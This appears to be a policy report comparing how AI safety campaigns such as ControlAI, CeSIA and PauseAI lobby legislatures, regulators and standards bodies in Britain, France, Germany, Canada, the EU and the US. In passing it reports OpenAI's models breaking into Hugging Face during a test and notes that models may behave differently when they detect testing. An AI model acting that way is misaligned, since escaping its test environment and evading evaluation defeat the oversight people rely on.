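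The German movement was already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The Social Democrats had opposed the plant since 1984, and even some politicians in the governing parties now voiced doubts. In France, every major party continued to support nuclear power. With an election approaching, the Dutch government quickly postponed its decision on two new power stations, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

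AI campaigners had a comparable shock in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and many expect another. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone advises preparing blueprints for rules that are politically impossible today, so that they are ready when interest returns. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives similar advice and adds that the politicians who take up AI after a shock will know less about it than those who work on it now, and will need to explain their answer to the public in a sentence. The Chernobyl comparison suggests that a draft law will probably be of little use unless some established politicians have already broken with the government's line, which takes longer to arrange than writing a draft.

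### Where six political systems decide on AI

The table gives the formal answers for the places where AI safety groups are most active. The practical answers often differ from them.

| | Who can introduce a law | Who can stop it | Next scheduled opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministers; any MP or peer, though with little time | The Commons majority; the Lords can usually delay a bill by about a year | G20 summit, late 2027 |
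| France | The prime minister; any deputy or senator | The National Assembly; the Constitutional Council | Presidential election, April 2027 |
| Germany | The federal government; the Bundesrat, which represents the states; a group or 5% of members in the Bundestag | The governing coalition; the Bundesrat on some laws; the constitutional court | Federal election, due in 2029 |
| Canada | Ministers; any MP or senator, within limits on spending | Either chamber | Federal election, due by October 2029 |
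| European Union | The European Commission, in nearly all cases | The European Parliament; at least four member states with over 35% of the EU's population | Parliament election and new Commission, 2029 |
| United States | Any member of Congress | Either chamber; 41 senators; the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override | New Congress, 3 January 2027 |

In Britain, the prime minister and the technology secretary decide AI policy, and a government with a solid majority can pass almost any AI law it wants. Backbenchers have the most influence when ministers need something from them. Sobel's March 2026 amendment on emergency shutdown powers may therefore have been a better way to pursue those powers than his own bill six months later. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment, as lgonza notes, and they attached it to the government's cyber security bill, which ministers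 wanted to pass. Briefing legislators suits Britain, as long as the campaign also looks for government bills to amend and talks to the officials whom ministers consult.

**France.** Voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints the prime minister. Most of the work on AI policy happens in the private offices of the president and ministers. Parliament has more influence than it used to, because no party or alliance has had a majority in the National Assembly since 2022 and deputies have brought down two prime ministers. But those disputes were about budgets, and EU law limits how far deputies can tighten the rules for AI models. Advocates in France are therefore better off working directly with a few advisers, at least between elections.

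In Germany, ministries write most laws, the coalition parties agree on them in advance, and members of the Bundestag rarely vote against their group. A member who wanted to do what Alex Sobel did in Britain would first have to persuade colleagues across their parliamentary group. The people to brief are the few members who handle digital policy for each governing party and the officials who draft laws for the ministries. Writing to all 630 members, as ControlAI wrote to every legislator in Britain, would mostly reach people who follow those specialists' lead.

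Canada's legislature works much like the British one, and individual MPs and senators can hold hearings and introduce bills. But ControlAI wants Canada to negotiate an international regime, and only the prime minister and cabinet can decide to do that. Briefing legislators makes sense as a way to put pressure on ministers, but the campaign also needs a second step aimed at the cabinet and the foreign ministry.

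In the European Union, members of the European Parliament can amend or reject an AI law but can't formally propose one, so campaigners with a public petition for a new law must first persuade the Commission to propose it. The AI Act is already in force, and the main decisions now concern how the Commission's AI Office applies it. This favours detailed written proposals to officials, backed by at least a few national governments.

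Power is more scattered in **the United States** than in any of the other five, and the November 2026 election changed who holds it. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) put their likely House total at 260.

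Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote indefinitely. Even if every Democrat supports an AI bill, it needs four Republicans. Wiblin thinks that is achievable, because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy already want action and Republican voters are about as worried as Democratic ones. A presidential veto is much harder to overcome. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and said before the election that he would "veto everything" a Democratic Congress sent him.

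Wiblin describes four ways to make progress anyway:

- Pass measures with large majorities in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft.
- Attach AI provisions to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.
- Question nominees for senior posts in the Senate, and reject those whose views on AI are far from its own.
- Hold hearings at which company staff must answer under oath.

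Only the first two change the law, and Wiblin doubts that all four together would be enough. For a small group, though, the hearings may achieve the most for the effort. The new majority can begin investigations in January without Republican votes. Its committee staff will need good questions, which is a reason to brief them as well as members.

Advocates in the United States can also work at the state level, where legislators and governors can enact their own AI laws without federal approval, unless Congress overrides state AI laws. California's SB 53 depended heavily on one committed state senator, Scott Wiener. A group with two employees may therefore do more by helping one such sponsor than by briefing the whole chamber.

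### Why CeSIA works mainly through ministers' advisers

People often ask Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of CeSIA, whether CeSIA should do in France what ControlAI does in Britain. He leans towards no, though he isn't completely sure.

He argues that the French constitution lets the executive dominate the political system and that the EU has already done most of the legislating through the AI Act. What remains is largely how officials apply the rules and what France says abroad. The AI Act also doesn't cover military AI or, in his reading, models that a company uses only internally, so any response to those will come from governments. International bodies such as the G7 and the OECD have no parliament. In Paris, he says, two or three people in the executive matter for AI, and talking to them is easier than persuading a whole parliament.

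The right approach to a meeting depends on the audience. Newcomers usually arrive with a prepared warning and deliver it regardless of what the listener needs, which Segerie calls the "bazooka" approach. He thinks this is acceptable with hundreds of legislators, because after one bad meeting there are many others to talk to, but dangerous with three or four advisers who all know one another. CeSIA tries to be useful first, by sending a short note on whatever the adviser is working on that month or introducing them to someone they should meet. Later the adviser may call with a question closer to CeSIA's own concerns. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

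Segerie still finds French deputies useful for open letters, committee questions and political cover, and if he had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to briefing deputies. He also makes some use of public opinion. In a poll CeSIA commissioned, French supporters of red lines for AI outnumbered opponents nine to one, so he can tell an adviser that a proposal carries little political risk.

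He acknowledges the objection that access to the executive depends on who is in office and may vanish on election day, which makes it a single point of failure. He also concedes that working through legislatures and public pressure is slower but has longer-lasting results. He answers that a movement needs both kinds of work, which is reasonable for the movement but doesn't protect CeSIA. France elects a new president in April 2027 and Emmanuel Macron can't stand again, so most of the advisers CeSIA knows could be gone by that summer.

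A critic who also works on AI policy in France raised a different problem. People criticise a public campaign's mistakes, so the campaign can improve, but outsiders never see a bad private memo. An inexperienced group could spoil relations with the few officials who matter, for itself and for everyone else, without finding out. The critic added that wanting to remain a trusted adviser discourages people from raising unwelcome points.

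Segerie replies that being useful before being insistent is meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience. He agrees that an adviser who never says what he believes becomes a sycophant. He cites some results that outsiders can check now or will soon be able to, including questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds in the G7's reporting framework for AI companies, and part of a UNESCO draft on red lines. He also changed his account to say that CeSIA had no part in most of the government decisions he had listed as examples of insider work.

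These answers are good on honesty but weaker on correction. A sentence in an official document proves that someone accepted it, but CeSIA can't learn from it which of its other memos did harm. Segerie uses the number of such citations as one of his main measures. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI makes a related criticism of counting them, which is that officials tend to adopt language they already found acceptable. A group doing this work could reduce the problem by having a former official with no stake in the group read its memos and ask the recipients what they thought.

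Segerie is probably right on the main question. British briefings were productive because backbenchers there can create trouble for ministers on AI, and French backbenchers are much less able to do so. Kitschelt's description of France as closed and centralised doesn't necessarily count against quiet advice, because the anti-nuclear movement was trying to stop one of the state's flagship programmes, whereas CeSIA mostly asks for additions that officials can accept. If CeSIA asked officials to support a ban on superintelligence, its position would be much closer to that of the anti-nuclear campaigners.

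The election calls for a change of plan until April. The people who will decide on AI in the next government are now working for presidential candidates, sitting in parliament or running the permanent civil service. Briefing some deputies and campaign teams would be an inexpensive way to prepare for different election results.

### ControlAI in Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI, by contrast, has taken its legislator briefings abroad with very few people. The table groups its results by their stage in the chain.

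| | Canada | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1 | About 1.2 | 1 |
| Period | Just over 9 months | About 9 months | Not stated |
| Access | More than 120 MPs and senators | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | Some of the 100-plus lawmakers briefed in Germany and Canada together by March 2026 |
| Public support | 33 at the campaign's launch | No total stated | 1 name on a web page in April 2026 |
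| Parliamentary action | Several committee hearings | A ban bill, with an uncertain link to ControlAI | None reported |
| Government adoption of the ask | None | None | None |

The American staffing and meeting figures come from lgonza, and the latest Canadian count comes from ControlAI. According to Andrea Miotti's summary, the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany doubled in two months from about 50. Across all four countries, the number rose from 279 in March to more than 400 later in 2026.

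These figures are strong evidence of access. One person briefed more than a quarter of the Canadian Parliament, at about 13 legislators a month. In Britain, three people each held a little over three meetings a month. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the British staff also worked on debates, amendments and keeping supporters active, but cold outreach clearly works in Ottawa. In Washington, ControlAI reached about one congressional office in six but only 3% of the members themselves, which is normal there because staff handle most policy meetings.

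The Canadian campaign also has an unusually well-qualified leader. Samuel Buteau spent more than ten years in AI research and worked with Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent scientists, at the Quebec institute Mila. Another group's first hire in a new country may not get the same reception.

Support is harder to interpret. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, the campaign launched days before the government published its national AI strategy. Thirty-three supporters from about 120 briefings would be roughly one in four, somewhat below the one in three that García Martínez achieved early on in Britain, but still respectable because the Canadian request goes further than the British one.

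Martin Champoux signed ControlAI's Canadian statement on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, so if the statement's 33 supporters include its whole caucus, one party's decision accounts for 22 of them. That would still be a success, and perhaps a more useful one, since a party can use its own debating time and bargain with the government. But winning over a party is different from persuading legislators one at a time, so a group copying the Canadian campaign should ask ControlAI how the Bloc came to sign.

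According to Miotti's summary, ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, with witnesses from ControlAI and several allied organisations. Records from the Senate of Canada (2026) confirm that Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, appeared before the transport and communications committee on 15 April, together with a professor of cybersecurity law. ControlAI also gave evidence to the Senate's human rights committee. When that committee opened its AI study, the chair described the subject as human rights and economic security, with particular attention to marginalised groups and work, according to the Senate of Canada. ControlAI may have got its argument into an inquiry that senators would have held anyway, which is well worth doing for a small group but is a smaller achievement than causing the inquiry.

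No government has adopted the ask. In September 2026 the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" but avoided saying whether AI threatened human existence, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in Bengio's safety research organisation, LawZero. Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body. This is closer to ControlAI's position than Canadian policy had been, but such a body needn't prohibit anything, and CityNews linked the sudden debate to a researcher's resignation and the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, sat on the same panel as Solomon and dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as gut feelings, so ministers can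 hear that view from a domestic employer.

The American bill is the closest thing to a policy result. Sanders and Casar proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for breaking their ban, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The draft that ControlAI had shared with congressional offices may have influenced them. But a single member can introduce a bill, and passing this one would take 60 senators and probably a veto-proof majority.

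ControlAI's claim that others can replicate its playbook across borders is therefore well supported for access, partly supported for public backing and unsupported for policy change. Most of the evidence also comes from Canada, which is the easiest case because it inherited its parliamentary system from Britain, its politicians work largely in English, and its backbenchers have similar powers to British ones. Germany is the better test because individual members can do much less there, but one supporter in April is too little evidence to judge by.

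Miotti's summary announces plans for a presence in every other G7 country, including France. If ControlAI briefs a hundred French deputies and advisers then attribute a change in the government's position to parliament, Segerie's case against the method will look much weaker. If a hundred deputies sign but no such change follows, the result will roughly match his prediction.

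## Dealing with different regulators and standards bodies

When ControlAI's subscribers emailed British politicians, the number of emails mattered because each could come from a voter. The same tactic would achieve little with a US federal agency drafting a rule. Anyone may comment on the draft, but the agency may not base its decision on how many people were for or against it, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). One comment with new data can influence the agency more than thousands of copies of a template.

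Legislators can act on any argument they like, whereas regulators work within a statute. Officials may agree with a campaign and still lack the power to do what it wants. Before taking a tactic from one regulator to another, campaigners should check seven features:

- Legal authority: which products and harms the law covers. In early 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, was investigating the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. It explained that the law didn't let it investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them.
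- Power to block a product before sale: with it, a regulator can act on a warning before anyone is harmed. Without it, campaigners usually have to show a breach afterwards.
- Power to inspect: a regulator that can demand internal documents can follow up a whistleblower's tip. One that relies on companies' consent may lose its access if it tries.
- Duty to answer public comments: where officials must reply to serious objections, a poor reply can be grounds for a lawsuit.
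- Independence from ministers: lobbying a minister may work with a body the minister directs, and backfire with one whose independence the law protects.
- Technical staff: specialists can use raw test results, while generalists need a finished proposal and may otherwise get one from industry.
- Burden of proof: if the maker must prove safety, serious doubt is enough to delay a product. If the regulator must prove danger, the same doubt may achieve nothing.

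### Commenting on a US agency's draft rule

US agencies make most of their binding rules through a procedure called notice-and-comment.

1. The agency decides to write a rule, using powers that Congress gave it. Anyone may petition for one, and some agencies publish an early notice asking for ideas.
2. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, generally within 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025).
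3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. Officials consider the comments and respond to them. If they don't, a court can send them "back to the drawing board", as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) puts it.
5. After another White House review, the agency publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

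An agency can skip the proposal in an emergency and take comments once the rule is in force.

Outsiders have the most influence before step three. Agencies respond to new data and analysis, but final rules rarely differ drastically from the proposals, according to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. This is partly because an agency that makes major changes may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. A small group therefore does better to petition or talk to officials early, and save its formal comment for details such as a definition or a reporting deadline.

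Commenting to a US agency is free and open to non-Americans. Someone who knows the subject could probably write a useful comment in a week or two. Suing an agency that ignored the comment would cost far more, so a small group would normally need a larger partner to sue.

The work can also fail for political reasons. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) invited comments on a proposal to require regular reports from developers of advanced models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule. Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent a draft rule on AI chip exports for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it within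 weeks without giving a reason.

Advocacy groups that are good at formal comments can now make little use of that skill on frontier models, because there is little published text to comment on. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Helping to draft the EU's code of practice

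The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for their models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission's AI Office invited applications in July 2024 from developers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined four working groups. They commented on the text but didn't vote on it. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and released the final version in July 2025.

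Comments on the first draft had the best chance of changing the code's structure, but participants had only two weeks to send them. They had less room to influence later drafts. For instance, the chairs initially proposed that every signatory assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but made this optional in the third draft despite objections from civil society. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised as privileged access.

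Taking part was free and mostly online. At a rough guess, following the whole process would have taken half of one person's time for ten months. Following only one working group would have taken considerably less time.

Advocates can't comment on drafts again until the code is next revised. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage revisions where appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge. Until then, a newcomer can send the office evidence of where the code falls short, such as an incident that its reporting rules would not have covered. Good comments could change the EU's drafts because the chairs were free to rewrite them, so anyone hoping to repeat the tactic in another country should first check who would be writing the text there.

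### Joining a technical standards committee

Laws often contain phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" and leave the details to engineers. Under the AI Act, if a company follows an officially recognised European standard, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

The main standards body for the AI Act is a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Its current work is on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. A group worried about superintelligence should check that a committee's work covers frontier models before spending time on it. The main international committee on AI, SC 42, belongs to the standards organisations ISO and IEC.

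Individuals usually join standards work through their national standards body, such as BSI in Britain, AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. Each body runs a committee that agrees a national position and nominates experts to the groups that draft the standards. The EU also funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. These organisations can attend and comment but not vote.

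A European standard normally goes through four stages.

1. Experts write a working draft, often over a year or more. Members can still change almost anything.
2. A public enquiry runs for about 12 weeks. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the countries vote.
3. The experts go through the comments and revise the text.
4. The countries hold a final vote, when only editorial corrections are possible.

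In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. For those standards, the enquiry is the last good opportunity for outsiders to influence the text.

Some national standards bodies let experts join for free, while others charge an annual fee. Staff time costs much more, because the work is slow and members gain influence by attending for years. Companies can pay engineers to attend for that long. A small campaign group could instead help someone who already has a seat, perhaps by drafting amendments for a consumer representative or paying an academic's travel costs.

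### Asking an agency to stretch an old power

A campaign that can't get a new law may ask an agency to apply an old one to AI. The US Supreme Court made this harder in June 2024, when it ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, that doctrine had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they thought another reading was better. Judges may still give weight to an agency's expertise, but they now decide for themselves what the statute means.

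The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates the difference with a case about electric motors. The Energy Department could set standards for "small electric motors" and applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that those weren't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would ask whether the department's reading was the best one.

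Rules for AI are especially exposed to this because the older statutes were written without frontier models in mind. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices dates from 1938. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and the 2024 reporting proposal relied partly on it, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

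Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, shows the risk of reusing a strategy after the legal conditions change. One appeals court had upheld earlier versions of the federal rules under Chevron, deferring to the agency's interpretation of the law. Bloomberg Law's *Net Neutrality Defeat Shows Judges’ New Clout in Agency Fights* (2025) reported that another court struck down the latest version in January 2025 after interpreting the communications law for itself. Campaigners who had copied the earlier strategy would have been relying on deference that courts no longer gave.

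US agencies still win most of their cases after *Loper Bright*, but less often than before. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* covers 91 cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of them, compared with at least 70% under *Chevron*.

| How the court treated the statute | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron-era ruling had settled its meaning | 5 | 5 |
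| Its meaning was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| It gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court had to choose the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |

The 89% figure warrants some caution, because a judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion has already accepted much of the agency's case. The overall fall in agencies' win rates is also disputed. A Justice Department tax lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* found them "pretty consistent".

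The center favours strong regulation and criticises the ruling. Ryan Mulvey, who worked on the winning side's briefs, replied in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that a lower win rate may simply show that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. But he accepts that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, and that courts should then respect the agency's policy choices.

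For campaigners, the wording of the statute now matters more than the sympathy of officials. If the statute doesn't clearly give the regulator discretion, campaigners may do better to ask for a sentence in a new law that does. The Institute for Law & AI suggests authorising the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" at its own discretion. A general power to make rules probably isn't enough.

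The ruling can also help campaigners for stricter rules. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. If the commission tried to override those laws using its existing powers, judges wouldn't have to accept how it interprets those powers.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

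The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and many people want a similar agency for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, describes how Congress expanded the FDA's powers after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. From 1938 makers had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked.

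Copying the FDA would mean finding a replacement for each thing its approvals rely on.

| | Medicines | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Defined product | A fixed compound, dose and use | A fixed version of a model with its tools and safeguards, and a rule on which updates need a new review |
| Trial endpoints | Outcomes chosen before a trial, such as survival | A test for each serious danger, with a pass mark set in advance |
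| Maker's duty to prove safety | No sale until the FDA accepts the evidence | A law against releasing a model, and perhaps training it, without approval |

Clinical endpoints are the hardest part of drug approval to replace when adapting it to AI. Doctors can count how many patients survive, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model will escape human control, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Certified Safe* supports an approval process for AI, but lists writing complete requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main obstacles.

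The FDA also weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for particular patients. For AI, there is no agreement on what would count as a benefit, according to the AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI 10 Key Insights* (2024). Many of the experts the institute brought together to discuss an FDA for AI concluded that AI should not have one "in that exact form".

Approval at the point of sale could also come too late, because an AI model, unlike a medicine in storage, can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. *Certified Safe* therefore borrows more from aircraft certification than from medicine. A developer would have to get permission before training a large model, agree on the tests with the regulator during training, and pass them before release.

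In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, compared a planned executive order to FDA approval. But the leaked draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Görgen (2026) pointed out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. Trump postponed even this voluntary order, worried that it "could have been a blocker". In June he signed a version asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, down from 90 in the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

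Görgen objected mainly to the draft giving much of the testing to the National Security Agency, which works in secret. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court.

Two AI companies have since proposed going further. OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, which noted that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. Anthropic's draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let a federal judge suspend a model, but only if the Commerce Department went to court and showed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Medicines law, by contrast, requires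 the company to make the case for release.

"An FDA for AI" is a poor request, because a politician can agree to it and then deliver a voluntary scheme. A campaign would do better to ask for the parts it wants by name, such as a ban on release without approval or a duty to publish test results.

### Britain's regulators and the EU AI Office

Britain has no general AI regulator. Since 2023 its governments have asked existing regulators to handle AI within their own fields, such as medical devices, finance or data protection. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no legal powers. In the EU, the AI Office has supervised general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

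| | EU AI Office | British sector regulators | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over frontier models | Yes | Only for uses in their field | None |
| Block before sale | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | Some, such as for medical devices | No |
| Inspect | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Usually, within their field | Only with the developer's agreement |
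| Answer comments | No duty to answer each one | Must consider replies when they consult | No duty |
| Independence | Part of the European Commission | Mostly independent of ministers | Part of the technology department |
| Technical staff | Some specialists, and an outside scientific panel | Few who work on frontier models | A large specialist team |
| Burden of proof | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks | Mostly on the regulator | On the institute, which has to find the danger itself |

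In Brussels, a group can compare what a developer promised under the code with what it did, and send the AI Office the evidence. Campaign groups have no formal right to complain about a model's developer, though companies that build on the model do. The scientific panel can issue an official alert about a dangerous model, so its members are worth briefing too. The office's remit is broad. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state's law, and more kinds of harm, including manipulation and violations of rights.

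In London, it wouldn't be obvious who should receive the same evidence. A sector regulator could act only if the developer had broken a rule in its own field, and the AI Security Institute couldn't order a change. A British group can still focus on a harm that an existing law covers, as in Ofcom's investigation of X. After Ofcom explained the gap in the online safety law's coverage of Grok, ministers announced that they would bring more chatbots under the law.

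For loss of control there is no comparable British law to extend, so campaigners have to ask ministers and Parliament for one.

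## Choosing local partners and obeying campaign law

Once a group knows whose decision it needs, it still has to find people in that country who can influence the decision, and a lawful way to pay them. It can't infer either from the country's political system. Britain and Canada have similar parliaments, but a charity that only lobbied could operate much more easily in Canada.

### What to find out about local civil society

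Unions can give a campaign members, money and meeting halls, but the size of their membership is a poor guide to their influence. About one worker in ten belongs to a union in both France and the United States, but French unions negotiate agreements covering nearly the whole workforce and can bring large crowds onto the streets of Paris, so their support would usually help a campaign more. Unions will want to talk about jobs first. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, writes in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore* that the group works with representatives of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, adding extinction risk to the union's own worries about digital copies of performers.

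Consumer and digital-rights groups in Brussels and Berlin have followed AI law for years. They know the officials and can spot a badly drafted clause, but many think talk of extinction distracts from surveillance and discrimination. A newcomer should meet these groups before any officials. Otherwise the groups may first hear of the newcomer's proposal when an official asks them about it.

American groups can apply to large private foundations, whereas groups in most other countries rely more on members, the state or donors abroad. Foreign funding can damage trust in a group enough to outweigh the benefit of the money, especially where the government already treats foreign-funded groups with suspicion.

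Protest laws vary even between democracies. British campaigners can march past AI companies' offices, but since 2023 they have risked prison if they lock themselves to a building. In Malaysia, only citizens have the right to organise or join a street assembly, so a British organiser couldn't lawfully lead a march in Kuala Lumpur.

### A branch, a chapter or an independent group

A campaign can hire its own staff in the new country, license volunteers there to use its name, or support a group that already exists.

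| | Branch run from abroad | Volunteer chapter | Independent local group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ControlAI in Canada | PauseAI Germany | CeSIA in France |
| Speed | Fast once it hires someone good | Slow and uneven at first | Fast if the group exists, slow if someone must found it |
| Control by the original campaign | High | Moderate: it can withdraw the name | Only what the two sides agree |
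| Local legitimacy | Weak, unless a respected local person leads it | Fairly strong, since members are constituents | Usually strongest |
| Durability | Lasts as long as the parent pays | Needs little money, but may not survive losing its leader | Depends on its own donors |

PauseAI has tried organising through volunteer groups more widely than anyone else in AI safety. It started in 2023 with one founder and an online chat server, and had groups in 17 countries by October 2026, according to *Pull the plug*, a Guardian article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Under the charter that PauseAI Global adopted in March 2026, a new local group needs approval before it can use the organisation's resources. It can become a chapter after showing that it can maintain a core team and run sustained campaigns. National groups set their own strategy and typically have their own legal entity, and most run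 on volunteers, according to PauseAI.

In June 2025 the British group ran PauseAI's first training conference in London. About 60 volunteers from around the world learned organising and advocacy, handed out leaflets and held a protest. Afterwards, the German volunteers organised a public statement, signed by about 150 professors, calling on their government to support red lines for AI. By mid-2026 they had also briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

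The director of PauseAI UK credits the conference with giving the Germans renewed purpose. That is plausible, but PauseAI UK organised the event, and nobody has compared the chapters that attended with those that didn't. People willing to travel to London for training are also the most likely to organise something afterwards. The German case does show that a chapter can do serious work on almost no money. The German chapter's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 101 members in January 2026, and no spending or paid staff for lobbying in 2025.

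The Germans also adapted PauseAI's request. They called for red lines instead of a pause, so professors could sign without endorsing a pause. A branch taking instructions from abroad might not have been free to make that change.

Their method of founding city groups is easy to copy. Once a local leader comes forward, a full-time volunteer helps plan the first event, travels to the city and hands out flyers with the new members. The group then joins a monthly call with the other city groups, and the national chapter keeps the group going if its leader moves away.

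An Australian volunteer had a harder start, spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the first meeting, a staffer said that frontier AI wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer described this in the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 funding appeal by PauseAI's leaders. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and can send an experienced member to a newcomer's first meeting. One of its directors estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction risk than in other complaints about AI, so the chapter works to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction risk.

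PauseAI Global can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. It has no such power over PauseAI US, an independent organisation that outsiders easily mistake for its American branch. In the same discussion, one critic refused to fund PauseAI Global while the two shared a name, because of what the critic considered personal attacks by Elmore on social media. Another reader went through Elmore's posts and liked many of them. A campaign that lets another organisation use its name without a licence will get the blame or credit for actions it can't control.

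Local partners' weak point is money. In spring 2026 PauseAI Global had enough to fund its British group only until the end of June and itself until October. The British group cost about £100,000 a year, but its public appeal had raised only about £5,000 shortly before the June deadline. Both organisations were still active in the autumn, but PauseAI France was more secure, as it had more than 100 paying members and employed its own staff. Small sums can also keep a chapter going. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month each for a year.

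For most campaigns, the best first step is probably to look for an independent group and offer it training or money. If there isn't one, the campaign can try starting a chapter, which takes few resources. A branch makes sense when a vote or summit is due within months and a suitable person is available to run it, as in Canada.

### Partners who want something else

PauseAI UK organised its February 2026 march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group co-founded by a founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that about 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The partners agreed on slowing AI down but on little else. Pull the Plug's *About Us* calls for citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would bind the government, and such an assembly might well reject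 a pause.

By October, Pull the Plug members were disrupting industry dinners and conferences. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies could use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. PauseAI had faced the same disagreement internally. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, two activists founded the more radical Stop AI after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them take illegal action.

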